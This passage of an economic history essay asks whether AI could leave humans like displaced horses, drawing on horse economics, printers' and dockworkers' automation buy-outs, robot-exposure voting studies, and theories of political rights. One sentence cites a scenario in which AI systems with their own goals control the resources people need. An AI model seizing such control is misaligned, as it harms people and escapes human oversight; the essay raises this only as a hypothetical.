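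One common objection is comparative advantage, the principle that even a worker who is worse at everything should still specialise in whatever they are least bad at. The LessWrong study shows why this did not save horses. Comparative advantage determines who should do which job, but does not guarantee that the job will pay for the worker's upkeep. Suppose a horse can plough 1 acre a day or move 5 ton-miles of freight, while a tractor can plough 5 acres or move 50 ton-miles. An owner with one of each and 3 acres to plough should use the horse for 1 acre, which frees the tractor to move 10 more ton-miles. If freight pays 4 cents a ton-mile (an invented figure), the horse adds 40 cents a day. If the horse costs 50 cents a day to keep, the owner is better off without it.

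Tractors also made feed cheaper, and the price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930. This did not keep horses in work, even though they could still pull as much as before. The study's author told a reader that this was because shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's time did not get cheaper in the same way. American farmers spent 792 million hours caring for horses and mules in 1944, or about 63 hours per animal. Horses also needed food when they were idle, and in 1956 about two thirds of the farms that still worked their animals used them for fewer than 10 days a year.

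Human upkeep might fall further if AI made nearly everything cheaper. In a comment on the study, its author uses a simple model to ask whether wages would keep up:

output = AₕL^α Kₕ^(1−α) + AᵣKᵣ

L is human work, Kₕ is the equipment that people use, and Kᵣ is equipment that runs without them. Aₕ and Aᵣ measure the productivity of human and automated methods. Investors put equipment wherever it earns more, so as automation improves, people have less equipment to work with. Wages hold steady only if Aₕ grows at 1 − α times the rate of Aᵣ. If 1 − α is a third and automation improves by 10 per cent a year, human methods have to improve by about 3.3 per cent. If they improve by only 2 per cent, wages fall by about 2 per cent a year and halve in 35 years. The model measures wages in goods, so it already allows for lower prices. It also assumes that machines and people make the same product, which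 critics of the horse analogy dispute.

Albrecht argues in *You are not a horse* (2026) that when automation makes one thing cheaper, people spend the savings on something else, often a service that requires more human work. About two thirds of American consumer spending now goes on services. Industries that buy the most software pay workers 67 per cent of their value added, compared with 55 per cent in those that buy the least. This does not show that software raised workers' share, because industries with many office workers may need more software.

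The economist Brad DeLong pointed out in Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* (2015) that the argument that new technology creates work by lowering prices applies just as well to horses. Savings from new technology did create work for horses throughout the railway age, but then stopped doing so. No one in 1900 could have predicted from the long record of new jobs what would happen once an engine could do nearly everything a horse did.

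Albrecht defines the horse outcome as a world in which no spending pays for any human work at any point in the supply chain, and argues that this is very unlikely. Horses themselves took a long time to reach the equivalent point. By 1956 their numbers had fallen by 85 per cent, but horse-drawn ploughs still did about 9 per cent of the work done with the most common type of plough.

Albrecht calculates that even if AI took over 85 per cent of the economy, and human work made up 30 per cent of the rest, labour would still receive at least 4.5 per cent of income (0.15 × 0.30). This minimum depends on the assumed percentages, and it would be a drastic fall. If labour started with 60 per cent of income, the economy would have to grow more than thirteenfold to keep total pay the same.

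The strongest reason to expect people to keep some work is that they want one another's company. The economist Dietz Vollrath, quoted in DeLong's *Must-read* (2016), calls this a built-in demand that horses lacked. Horses had a small equivalent in the demand for racing and riding. The United States had 5.3 million horses, mules and similar animals in 1999, nearly all kept for recreation. That was more than in 1960, but about a fifth of the peak.

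Albrecht responds to Philip Trammell, who expects AI to keep inventing products that compete with human services, much as new drinks reduced original Coca-Cola's share of the soda market from half to less than a fifth. Albrecht argues that these products would have to draw spending away from every kind of human service at once. That is a good reason to doubt that human work will disappear, but the remaining work could still employ far fewer people or pay them much less.

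### Owning, voting and revolting

In *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, Brynjolfsson and McAfee (2015) write that Leontief missed important differences between humans and horses, including that people can own capital, vote and revolt. Leontief had made the point about voting himself in 1979, when he wrote that people are not horses because they can reason and vote. In 1983 he joked that Congress might have kept 20 million unemployed horses at pasture if they had been able to join a party. His serious proposals were shorter working hours and public payments to supplement wages.

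Ownership protects people only if they own enough. Brynjolfsson and McAfee quote the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of a population generally owns little more than 5 per cent of the wealth. They suggest spreading ownership through public dividends and cite Alaska, where voters approved a state oil fund by two to one and most residents received $1,884 from it in 2014. Lowenstein imagines a harsher case, in which AI systems with goals of their own control the resources that people need. Horses were in that position. People were fond of them but would not set aside tens of millions of acres to feed animals they no longer used.

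American farmers used their land and votes to get Congress to support their incomes. But the country still needed their crops, so their success does not show whether votes give people power when nobody needs their work.

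## Typesetters and dockworkers who bargained over machines, 1886 to today

Typesetters and dockworkers had strong unions before the machines arrived, so they could bargain directly with their employers, whereas farmers who lost the market for horse feed turned to Congress. Several times the unions accepted a machine in return for money, shorter hours or a job for life. These buy-outs usually served existing members well but did not stop the number of jobs from falling.

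### The Linotype

A compositor set type by picking metal letters out of a case one at a time, much as printers had done in the sixteenth century. The Linotype, which the New York Tribune began using in 1886, cast whole lines of type from a keyboard. The economist George Barnett (1926), in *Chapters on Machinery and Labor*, put hand composition at no more than 1,000 ems an hour (an em is a printer's measure of type) and Linotype composition at 4,000 to 6,000. By January 1904 about 7,500 Linotypes were running in the United States and Canada, and he estimated how many hand compositors they could replace:

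7,500 machines × 4 compositors × 1.5 shifts × 0.8 = 36,000 compositors

The 0.8 allows for a shorter day, since operators worked about eight hours and compositors had worked ten.

In 15 New York offices that had installed 293 typesetting machines by 1895, the number of printers fell from 1,512 to 968, or by fewer than two per machine. The loss was limited largely because the offices trained their own compositors as operators. A depression made the mid-1890s worse for printers, and many older men who could not work the keyboard fast enough left the trade. But cheaper typesetting encouraged newspapers to print more pages, and after 1897 the extra work more than made up for the labour saved.

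The International Typographical Union decided to accept the Linotype in 1888, when fewer than 100 were in use. A year later the union ruled that only trained printers could operate the machine. Local branches agreed to lower pay for members who were learning, and some bought or rented machines for them to practise on. The union's president advised against competing with the Linotype on price, because hand rates would have had to fall by 40 to 60 per cent. By 1904 operators in the ten largest American cities earned slightly more for eight hours' work than hand compositors had earned for ten in 1891.

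Samuel Gompers, who led the American Federation of Labor, credited the union's strength for this success. Barnett thought the printers' skill mattered more. Non-union offices, which could hire anyone, also put printers on the machines, and so did employers abroad. Some American employers tried unskilled operators and gave up. A Linotype's output depended on the operator, while its rent, power and upkeep cost about the same however much type it set. In an invented example, these costs are 4 dollars a day. With a printer who earns 4 dollars a day and sets 32,000 ems, the office pays 25 cents per thousand ems. With a typist who earns 2 dollars and sets 20,000, it pays 30 cents, so the printer is cheaper even at twice the wage.

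### Stonecutters and bottle blowers

Barnett compared the Linotype with machines in two other crafts. He concluded that the loss of skill depended on how fast employers adopted the machine, how easily workers could move within the trade, how much falling prices raised demand, how many workers the machine replaced, and how useful the old skill was in running it.

| Machine | Hand workers that one operator could match | Use of the old skill | Demand for the product | Result for the craft |
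|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linotype | 4 | Nearly all of it | Grew enough to replace the lost work | Few losses, mostly older men |
| Semi-automatic bottle machine | 4 | Some | Grew quickly | Few losses |
| Stone-planer | 8 | Some | Did not grow | About half displaced by 1915, partly by other tools |
| Automatic bottle machine | up to 18 | Almost none | Grew, but not enough | From nearly 10,000 men in 1907 to about 1,500 in 1924 |

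The stonecutters fought the planer, a machine that smoothed and shaped building stone. In June 1899 their Chicago union forced contractors to stop every planer in the city, leaving more than $100,000 worth of machinery idle. The ban lasted only about a year, and much of the work moved to the quarries. Barnett thought stonecutters could have run many of the planers if their union had accepted the machines. The bottle blowers instead cut their prices to compete with the automatic machine but still lost the work.

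Barnett concluded that union policy could do little to change how many jobs survived. Four cases are too few to prove this, since the printers had both a sensible policy and a favourable machine. But the behaviour of non-union offices is hard to explain unless printers were the best operators. The union probably had more influence over who got the new jobs. It kept apprentices off the machines almost entirely until 1903, because they would have learned faster than the displaced compositors.

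Unions were much better at protecting the wages of those who stayed than at protecting jobs. Stonecutters' pay hardly fell while half the jobs in their trade disappeared, because the other building unions helped them enforce their rates.

### New York's printers, 1962 to 1974

By the 1960s publishers wanted to replace the Linotype with photographic and computerised typesetting, which needed much less of the printers' skill. In New York they had to negotiate with Local 6 of the Typographical Union, known as "Big Six". Freeman's *Working-Class New York* (2000) describes how the local controlled the newspapers' composing rooms, where even the foremen were members and publishers could hardly automate anything without its consent. *Bogus! When Typesetters Were Paid To Set Copy That Was Thrown Away* (2019) describes another union rule, under which printers reset advertisements that had arrived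 ready-made and then melted down the type.

In December 1962 Big Six, the New York typesetters' union, began a strike that closed most of the city's newspapers for 114 days. 6sqft's *How two 1960s strikes shaped NYC's newspaper culture forever* puts the cost at more than 100 million dollars for the papers and 50 million for their 19,000 employees. President Kennedy publicly criticised the union's demands. The settlement strictly limited the use of punched tape that could drive a Linotype automatically, and banned layoffs caused by the tape. Time's *Unions* reports that when the New York Post later tried to install a computer, the union asked for half of the wage savings, and the paper gave up the computer.

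The union's position weakened in May 1974, when the Daily News printed two million papers a day without its printers. That July the News and the New York Times signed an eleven-year contract with Big Six. It guaranteed jobs for life to 1,785 people, 810 of them at the Times, according to History of Information. In return, the papers could automate as much as they liked, ignore seniority when they assigned work, and leave posts empty when people left. The papers also gave each printer six months' paid leave and offered $2,500 to anyone who agreed to retire. Members approved the contract by 1,009 to 41. The Times set its last issue by Linotype on 2 July 1978.

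The papers bought out the printers even though one of them could already publish without them. In the 1960s they had bargained away their right to introduce new automation, and the Times still depended on 160 Linotypes. A long dispute could therefore have delayed the savings from computers by years. In the simplest case, that delay sets the most an employer will pay for a buy-out:

highest payment = yearly saving from the machine × years the group can delay it

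Suppose a machine would save an employer 3 million dollars a year and cost the current workers 9 million in earnings over the rest of their careers. If the workers can delay it for four years, the employer will pay up to 12 million to avoid the delay, so a deal can leave both sides better off. If they can delay it for only one year, they can get at most 3 million, a third of what they stand to lose.

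### Wapping, 1986

London's newspaper printers had at least as much control over their work as New York's. Only union members could fill a vacancy, and the unions decided how many people worked each shift. Blissett's *Fatally Divided?* describes an earlier chance of a buy-out. SOGAT, one of the two main print unions, had a national policy of offering more flexible working in return for job security, but the production workers' branches at Rupert Murdoch's News International refused to carry it out. They had won a year-long dispute at The Times in 1979, against national advice to compromise, and thought they could win again.

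Murdoch meanwhile equipped a new plant at Wapping, in east London, supposedly for a new evening paper. He had approached the electricians' union about setting up the machinery. The union's leader, Eric Hammond, replied that his members "could operate it as well", according to an account quoted by the left-wing Morning Star. When the printers went on strike in January 1986, News International dismissed 5,500 people and moved production of its papers to Wapping, where journalists could enter their articles directly into computers. History & Policy's *Going to the Press* (2011), a record of a meeting of people involved in the dispute, reports that the company offered journalists £2,000 and private health insurance to move, and hired the non-union haulier TNT to deliver the papers so that railway workers could not stop them.

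Union action against other companies had recently become illegal. Courts ordered the unions to end it and seized their funds when they refused. The police made 1,262 arrests during the year of picketing, according to Hackney Museum's *The Wapping Dispute (1986-1987)*. The unions gave up in February 1987. Hammond's union never won recognition at Wapping either.

Historians disagree about whether the printers could have won. Some think the new technology and hostile laws made defeat inevitable, while others blame divisions among the unions. Blissett emphasises personal feuds, especially between SOGAT's leader, Brenda Dean, and the branches at News International. But New York's newspaper unions were divided in 1974 too, and the printers there still got jobs for life. The clearer difference is that Murdoch had a replacement plant, workforce and fleet of delivery lorries ready, all outside the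 printers' control, so their strike could barely delay him. The electricians could have delayed him, so their split with the printers was especially damaging.

### Containers and the Pacific agreement of 1960

Dockworkers once loaded ships in gangs, stacking sacks and crates into a load, hoisting it aboard in a sling, and stowing the pieces by hand in the hold. A container is a standard metal box that a factory or warehouse fills before it reaches the port. A crane then moves it between lorry, train and ship, so no gang has to touch the goods inside. The first commercial container service began in 1956. Ships that had spent most of a week in port could leave after a day.

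The Pacific coast dockworkers' union, the ILWU, made a deal with employers while containers were still rare. Under the terms in ILWU Local 19's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement* (1960), employers, who had already put 1.5 million dollars into a fund, promised another 5 million a year for five and a half years, for a total of 29 million. The fund paid for early retirement and other benefits. It also guaranteed workers pay for a minimum number of hours a week if machines reduced their work, but not if trade declined. The benefits would shrink if the money ran short.

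In return, the union gave up rules that had made work for its members. Employers could use labour-saving machines, decide the size of most loads and stop moving the same cargo twice. They no longer had to hire more men than a job needed, although the agreement set a minimum gang for ordinary cargo and forbade overworking individuals. A stoppage that broke the agreement could cost the fund up to $13,650 a day.

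FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* estimates that employers saved about 200 million dollars during the contract, so the fund equaled roughly ten months of their savings. The dockworkers may have accepted too little, but they avoided the usual losses. Lincoln Fairley, who wrote a 1979 history of the agreement, found that the union had shrunk without a single layoff and that earnings had risen, according to Air Freight News. The deal did not prevent a strike in July 1971, when 15,000 Pacific dockworkers walked out, partly because employers had refused the job security they wanted.

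Later contracts also allowed automated terminals, as the employers' group, the Pacific Maritime Association, noted in a 2019 letter. The group's *Contract Highlights* reports that full-time registered workers earned an average of 243,000 dollars in 2024. The employers' figure leaves out anyone who is not fully registered or does not work full time.

On the east coast, a strike led to a similar exchange in 1964. Dockworkers accepted smaller gangs, and employers guaranteed regular workers in New York 1,600 hours' pay a year, even if there was less work. A charge on each ton of cargo funded the guarantee. Freeman reports that the port had more than 35,000 registered dockworkers in 1954, 21,600 dockworkers and cargo checkers in 1970, and about 8,000 dockworkers in 1989. The 1989 workforce moved 50% more cargo than the 1954 workforce had, or about six and a half times as much per worker. Containers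 caused only part of the decline in jobs, because a state commission had begun removing occasional workers from the docks before containers arrived.

### The east coast strike of 2024

In October 2024, about 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) closed ports on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts for three days. They returned to work after employers agreed to raise the top hourly rate from $39 to $63 over six years. The two sides postponed negotiations over automation until January. In December, President-elect Donald Trump took the union's side, writing that the savings from automation were "nowhere near" the harm it did to workers (Transport Topics' *Port Strike Averted as Dockworkers Ratify New Contract*).

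Fortune (2025) reported that the January agreement gave ports more freedom to introduce new equipment but ruled out full automation. Most of the argument was about semi-automated cranes, which do part of their work without an operator. Employers must add one job for each of these cranes, including those they already have. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* points out that even with the added jobs, these cranes will provide less work than ordinary ones would, and that the new jobs in New Jersey will be in maintenance. The Port of Virginia plans to add 36 semi-automated cranes to the 116 it has.

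Schuler (2025) reports in *Done Deal* that employers also agreed to return an entire fund that collects payments on containers for the workers. Nearly 99 per cent of those voting approved the contract in February 2025, and it runs until 30 September 2030.

### The people who were never hired

A buy-out covers people who already have the job. The Pacific agreement limited its main benefits to "present fully registered" workers. Partly registered "B" men, who got work when the fully registered list ran out, had some welfare and holiday benefits but could not claim the new ones, according to the encyclopedia article *Mechanization and Modernization Agreement 1960*. A closed list makes a buy-out affordable because the employer knows how many people it must pay and that the number will fall every year. It also gives members a reason to accept, since they do not have to share the money with newcomers.

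Most of the loss therefore falls on people who would have entered the trade later. If a typical member has 15 years left to work, and the job would have lasted another 45, a lifetime guarantee covers only a third of the lost work. The railroad telegraphers' agreement of 1965 had the same effect, since the railways did not have to replace protected workers who left. A 20-year-old who wanted to be a compositor in New York in 1975 could not vote on the contract or claim compensation from anyone.

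Freeman calls it a magnificent achievement that a generation of printers and dockworkers finished their careers in security, but notes that unions generally failed to save such jobs for later generations. Many workers did not mind, because they hoped their children would escape manual work. Other jobs were also growing, including those in New York air transport, where employment rose from 29,600 in 1958 to 56,700 in 1969. But printers and dockworkers were among those who encouraged their children to follow them into their trades while there were still jobs.

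### Income or power?

New York's printers kept their income but lost their power. Computers emptied the composing rooms within a few years, and the union survived only by merging with the much larger Communications Workers of America (CWA). Newspapers could now publish even when most of their staff were on strike, and two decades after the buy-out, the Daily News and the Post used that freedom to attack their remaining unions. In Detroit, newspapers later offered to buy back printers' lifetime job guarantees. According to the CWA, about 90 printers could take early retirement and $70,000 each.

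The city's lift operators had even clearer leverage. At the end of the Second World War, they brought New York to a standstill by refusing to work. They lost that leverage once passengers could press the buttons themselves, and the number of operators fell from more than 24,000 in 1950 to 11,000 in 1970. Their union won severance pay, pensions and retraining for some of them.

Dockworkers kept both their income and their power because, although containers eliminated the work gangs, nearly all the cargo still passes through a few ports, where a small number of people can stop it. The 2025 contract covers only 24,000 container workers at 14 ports, according to FreightWaves' *ILA members overwhelmingly approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports*. This leverage may also have helped them politically, since Trump offered his support when a second strike could have closed the ports days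 before his inauguration. But leverage does not guarantee political sympathy. Kennedy rebuked New York's printers in 1963, although they had it too.

Buy-out money therefore does little to preserve a group's power, which depends on whether the employer still needs the members once the machine is running. Early bargaining helps because a union can ask for control over the new work as well as compensation for the old, as the Typographical Union did in 1889 and Hollywood's writers tried to do with AI in 2023. For the ILA, the ban on full automation may matter more in the long run than the pay rise. Employers who could run a terminal without ILA members would have much less reason to offer them another contract like this one in 2030.

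## Factory automation and voting, 1980 to today

Typesetters and dockworkers bargained over machines through strong unions. Many factory workers who have lost work to robots since the 1980s had weaker unions or none, but unlike England's handloom weavers and threshers, nearly all of them could vote. In *Political machinery*, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) ask whether Britain could have industrialised if ordinary workers had been able to vote. Researchers have mostly studied how workers exposed to robots vote, and there is much less evidence on whether their votes have brought them any help.

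### Measuring exposure to robots

An industrial robot is a programmable machine that can do several tasks, such as welding, assembly and packing, without an operator. The International Federation of Robotics counts robots by country and industry, but not by town. Researchers therefore estimate an area's exposure from the industries it had before the robots arrived:

exposure = sum over all industries of (industry's share of local jobs × national rise in robots per 1,000 workers in that industry)

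Suppose carmakers add 20 robots per 1,000 workers and no other industry adds any. A district with 10 per cent of its jobs in car factories has an exposure of 2 robots per 1,000 workers, while a district with 1 per cent has an exposure of 0.2. Researchers then check whether votes shifted more in the first district.

This comparison can mislead because firms buy more robots in good years, when voters may also be happier with established parties, and because strong local unions can affect both robot purchases and votes. Many studies therefore use an instrument, as Caprettini and Voth did with soil and threshing machines. These studies predict how many robots a country's industries install from the number the same industries installed in other countries. French carmakers' purchases depend on what robots cost and can do, not on politics in a German town. The method fails if something else, such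 as a worldwide slump in car sales, hit the same industries everywhere and also changed how people voted.

A district measure treats everyone in the district alike. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019), in *We Were the Robots*, also built a personal measure for western Europe. They did not want to rely on people's current jobs, because a factory worker who lost his job to a robot and now cleans a restaurant would appear to be safe from automation. Instead, they used labour surveys from the early 1990s to estimate which jobs someone of a given age, sex, education and region would probably have held:

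personal exposure = national growth in robots × sum over all occupations of (probability of holding the job × ease of automating it)

### Trump in 2016 and Europe's radical right

Frey and colleagues compared the growth of robots from 2011 to 2015 with the change in the Republican vote between 2012 and 2016 in 3,108 US counties. Before any adjustment, one more robot per 1,000 workers was associated with a gain of 2.0 percentage points for Donald Trump. The figure fell to 0.5 points after they adjusted for education, race, manufacturing, Chinese imports and other differences, and compared only counties in the same state. It rose to 1.3 points when they used each area's industries in 1980 as an instrument. They also used European robots as an instrument, but with all the adjustments, European robots barely predicted American robots. The resulting estimate, 6.8 points with a margin of error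 of nearly 12, is too imprecise to be useful.

Frey and colleagues then used the 1.3-point estimate to calculate how the election would have gone if the increase in robots had been 95 per cent smaller. Hillary Clinton would have won three more states and the presidency. But she would have needed Pennsylvania, which she would have carried by only 0.01 per cent of the vote. The last column below repeats the calculation with the 0.5-point estimate:

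| State | Trump's actual lead | Lead with few new robots (1.3-point estimate) | Lead with few new robots (0.5-point estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.22% | −3.75% | −1.4% |
| Wisconsin | 0.76% | −0.26% | 0.3% |
| Pennsylvania | 0.72% | −0.01% | 0.4% |

With the smaller estimate, only Michigan's result changes and Trump still wins. Robots probably helped him in some industrial areas, but the evidence that they decided the election is weak.

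Anelli and colleagues studied 83 elections in 14 European countries between the early 1990s and 2016. A one-standard-deviation rise in a region's exposure to robots, or about 22 extra robots per 100,000 workers over two years, raised the radical right's share of the vote by 1.8 percentage points; that share averaged 5.7 per cent. In surveys of nearly 100,000 voters, a similar rise in personal exposure increased the probability of voting for the radical right by 1.3 to 2.8 points, depending on how the researchers rated the risk to each occupation.

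Left-wing parties did not benefit, even though other studies find that workers at risk of automation want more redistribution. Support for the pro-trade left and the free-market right fell. In an 11-country study by Im, Mayer, Palier and Rovny, summarised by IFOW, the radical right drew its gains largely from the mainstream right.

Later results are less uniform. Bekhtiar (2025), in *The decline of manufacturing employment and the rise of the far-right*, attributes about a third of the Austrian far right's gains between 1995 and 2019 to the loss of factory jobs, with trade and robots contributing about equally. But the robot estimate is uncertain. A one-standard-deviation rise in robots increased the far-right vote by about 1.2 per cent of its previous level. The standard error is 2.0 when Bekhtiar groups errors by Austria's nine states, so the effect could easily be zero. The standard error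 falls to 0.2 with a method that allows for similar errors in places with similar industries.

Schöll and Kurer reach a different conclusion about regions in *How technological change affects regional voting patterns*, a study of West Germany. They agree that threatened workers may move to the radical right. But new technology also brings in workers trained for growing sectors, who tend to hold progressive views, and this effect is larger. A region can therefore become less populist overall even if its remaining machine operators become more populist.

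### Voters who stay at home

The Republican share of the vote can rise without anyone switching parties if Democrats stop voting. Chugunova, Keller and Samila (2023), in *Structural Shocks and Political Participation in the US*, studied turnout from 2000 to 2016 and found that a one-standard-deviation rise in exposure to robots reduced turnout in presidential elections by 1 percentage point. They estimate that about a million fewer people voted over a typical eight-year period because of robots. Survey data show that the fall was concentrated among people whose jobs were most at risk of automation.

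Chinese imports reduced household incomes about as much as automation did, but they did not reduce presidential turnout, and they raised turnout in House elections. To find out why, Chugunova and colleagues ran an online experiment in which people considered layoffs caused by either automation or imports. Participants thought both were equally important, but they saw automation as more inevitable and the federal government as less able to deal with it. That would give people less reason to vote over automation.

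Political campaigns also ran fewer and cheaper advertisements in areas exposed to robots. In those advertisements, they were more likely to blame unemployment on trade and less likely to mention social security. In a 2016 speech at a metal recycling plant in Pennsylvania, Trump blamed politicians for moving jobs to Mexico and overseas. Frey and colleagues note that he barely mentioned technology during the campaign. Yet in a 2014 survey, 35 per cent of unemployed Americans of prime working age said technology was one reason they were out of work, compared with 32 per cent who cited jobs going overseas.

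Voters may respond to automation by demanding protection from trade. Anelli and colleagues cite research by Di Tella and Rodrik, who found that people favour import barriers even when technology caused the job losses. Politicians can also blame foreign competitors and offer tariffs as a familiar remedy, while robots usually belong to a local employer that voters want to keep.

### Losing rank without losing the job

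The estimated effects on voting are too large to come only from people who lost their jobs to robots. If an area has about as many voters as workers, each additional robot implies roughly 80 more radical-right votes in the European district estimate and 13 more votes for Trump in the main American estimate. But research cited in *Automation, workers' skills and job satisfaction* finds that a robot displaces about three workers in the United States and about two in German manufacturing. Either most of the extra votes came from people who still had jobs, or the estimates also include the effects of other changes in industrial areas.

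*The Declining Middle* (Kurer 2020) gives a reason why people who still have jobs would react to automation. Routine workers, such as clerks and machine operators, make up 25 to 30 per cent of the workforce in rich democracies. Most are not dismissed when technology reduces the need for them. Many stay until they retire, and employers hire fewer replacements, much as telephone companies did after the switch to dial. Those who stay keep a decent wage and often a permanent contract, but their occupation shrinks and other people's incomes rise faster than theirs.

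Kurer followed routine workers in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom over time and compared those who stayed in routine work with those who moved up, moved down or lost their jobs. A sense of falling behind other groups led people to support conservative and especially right-wing populist parties, while unemployment and acute hardship did not. In an early version of the paper, Kurer reported that this support faded once people left routine work, even if they left for something worse. If he is right, losing status affected these workers' votes more than losing income did.

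Status and income are harder to separate than this suggests. Kurer and the political scientist Bruno Palier, writing on an LSE blog, describe related research in which the people most likely to vote for the radical right had jobs at high risk of automation and incomes that just covered their monthly expenses or fell short. These voters had good reason to worry about money, though they were not destitute.

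Critics of economic explanations argue that immigration, cultural change or education accounts for the same votes. Education is especially hard to rule out with the personal measure that Anelli and colleagues use. Within one country and election, everyone faces the same national growth in robots, so the measure ranks people only by age, sex, education and region. Men with little schooling might prefer the radical right for reasons unrelated to automation.

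Anelli and colleagues compared people of the same social class who held similar values, including on gay rights. The estimated effect of exposure to automation on radical-right voting fell by about a quarter but remained clear. Their published version, *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (2021), also adjusts for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing status and exposure to globalisation, and still finds an effect. These adjustments make it less likely that education and values explain the whole result, but they cannot rule out every other difference between more and less educated people.

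By Bekhtiar's calculation, immigration also contributed to the rise of the Austrian far right, slightly more than the entire decline of manufacturing did. But economic and cultural causes can reinforce each other. In an experiment cited by Anelli and colleagues, people who had to choose whom to lay off proposed dismissing more immigrants when the layoffs were due to automation than when they were due to a general restructuring.

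### What exposed voters got in return

Politicians noticed these voters. Petrova, Schubert and colleagues (2024), in *Robotization and the Political Response of Politicians*, found that Trump made more visits late in the 2016 campaign to areas with more robots. A one-standard-deviation rise in exposure to robots increased his visits by about 0.8 in October and 0.5 in November, although the increase over the whole campaign was not statistically clear. Clinton's visits showed no such pattern.

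On average, an area's exposure to robots did not affect how far left or right its representatives in Congress voted. In areas with many factory jobs, however, their voting records moved slightly to the right, by 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1 for each unit of exposure. Representation changed in these areas, but this doesn't show that workers benefited, because Petrova and colleagues measured members' general ideology, not whether they voted for retraining or wage support.

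There is less direct evidence on policy, and much of it concerns trade. The main American programme for displaced workers, Trade Adjustment Assistance, began in 1962 and offered retraining and income support to workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition, but not to those replaced by machines. In July 2022 Congress let the programme stop accepting new groups of workers.

General welfare payments made up for little of the loss. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson estimated that each additional $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker reduced an area's annual wage income by about $549 per adult, while government payments rose by about $58 per person. *Technology and precariousness*, published in Sociology Lens, reports that labour-market institutions in Europe did little to protect routine workers from declining job quality, especially during recessions.

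Unions might have turned these workers' votes into specific demands. Stanig told PsyPost, in *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, that he suspected the decline of unions was one reason the reaction had favoured the right. Anelli and others later studied 15 western European countries from 2002 to 2018 and found that union membership fell in regions more exposed to robots. It fell because jobs moved from unionised industries to less unionised ones. Membership did not clearly fall within the industries that installed the robots.

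American farmers won price supports after their organisations campaigned for specific bills, whereas voters exposed to robots have mostly backed parties that promise protection in general terms. Kurer and Palier write that the radical right offers almost no concrete remedies, and they cite Jane Gingrich's finding that mainstream parties have limited scope to compensate people who lose from economic change. Money may not be the main obstacle to compensating them. Colantone told Bocconi University that firms that adopt robots tend to be successful, so in principle they produce wealth that governments could redistribute.

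Kurer suggests that ordinary welfare policy may do little to stop right-wing populism, because it does not restore a worker's standing. A pension or a training grant can still help someone who goes on voting for the radical right. A policy can also win votes without bringing the jobs it was meant to bring. Autor and other economists found that the tariffs Trump imposed in 2018 and 2019 did not raise employment in the protected industries, while foreign retaliation reduced employment, mainly in farming. Yet people in the areas the tariffs were meant to protect became more likely to vote for his re-election in 2020.

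## Does political power depend on being economically useful?

People who lost factory work to robots kept the right to vote, although it has brought them little help so far. Several theories hold that rulers share power only with people whose work, taxes or military service they need. This idea combines the claim that people gained political rights because states needed them with the claim that they would lose those rights, or find them useless, if the need disappeared. The worry about AI depends on the second claim, but researchers have mostly tested the first.

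### Soldiers and taxpayers

The sociologist Stanislav Andreski argued in *Military Organization and Society* (1954) that societies become more equal when a larger share of the population serves in the army. Rulers who need most men to fight must keep them willing, and men with weapons and training are harder to exploit.

In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, the American sociologist Charles Tilly (1985) linked political rights to rulers' need for taxes as well as soldiers. A ruler fighting his rivals takes the men, food and money he needs from the people he controls, and some of them resist. Where resistance is strong, he makes concessions, such as guaranteed rights, courts of appeal and representative assemblies. These then limit what he and his successors can do.

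Tilly borrows a simple calculation from the economic historian Frederic Lane, in which a prince who spends 50 on armed force and collects 75 in taxes keeps 25. To extend the example with invented figures, suppose his subjects resist and his costs rise to 70, so he keeps only 5. If an assembly agrees to taxes of 70 and its consent brings his costs back to 50, he keeps 20, so he gains by sharing power. His subjects win the assembly because they can make themselves expensive to rule. A prince with a silver mine or a foreign patron has less reason to make this bargain. Tilly saw this in countries that got their weapons from abroad, where armies had never had to bargain with taxpayers and easily overshadowed every other organisation.

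Tilly admitted that his essay offered "no evidence worthy of the name". Ten years later, in *The Emergence of Citizenship in France and Elsewhere*, he offered some evidence from the French Revolution. In 1790 only men with some wealth could vote, and they had to enrol in the National Guard to do so. In 1792, with France at war, the revolutionaries extended the vote to men without property, largely arguing that those who might have to fight should help choose the government. They still excluded servants and vagrants.

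But the vote did not make men willing to serve. When the government called for more troops in March 1793, much of western France rose in revolt. Around 1800, nearly every department south of a line from La Rochelle to Lyon reported at least 30 per cent of its conscripts missing. Tilly therefore describes citizenship as the result of long conflict over what people and the state owed each other, rather than a single exchange of votes for soldiers.

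The timing of some later reforms also supports a link with war. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to servicemen from the age of 19, but took it away from conscientious objectors for five years. The economists Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen studied European voting reforms from 1820 to 1938 and found some evidence that war encouraged them, but stronger evidence that revolutions in neighbouring countries did. Japan and New Zealand are clear exceptions to the link with war. Japan conscripted commoners from 1873 but did not let all adult men vote until 1925, and New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without needing them as soldiers.

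The decline of conscription helps to test whether people keep rights they gained because the state needed them. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage attribute the rise of huge armies to railways, which could move and feed them, and their decline to weapons that could strike accurately from a distance. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, after campaigners had argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote. It ended the draft two years later, and 18-year-olds kept the vote.

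When mass armies disappeared, people may have suffered a less visible loss, because one case for taxing the rich became weaker. Scheve and Stasavage argue in *Taxing the Rich* (2016) that governments taxed the rich most heavily around the world wars, when voters could say that people who profited from a war should pay for it while others fought. However, young Americans who no longer had to fight were still workers and taxpayers, so their experience is evidence only about the loss of military usefulness.

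### What oil does to accountability

Oil revenue can free a government from relying on its people's taxes. The economist Hossein Mahdavy described Iran as a rentier state in 1970, and Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed the idea in *The Rentier State* (1987). In their account, people who pay little tax have less reason to watch how the government spends its money, and they cannot put pressure on it by refusing to pay. The government can also use the oil money to reward supporters and pay for police.

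The political scientist Michael Ross tested this in 2001 with data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He found that countries more dependent on oil exports were less democratic. But countries with and without oil differ in many other ways, so Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods, in some cases from 1800. They reported in 2011 that countries had not generally become less democratic as their resource income grew.

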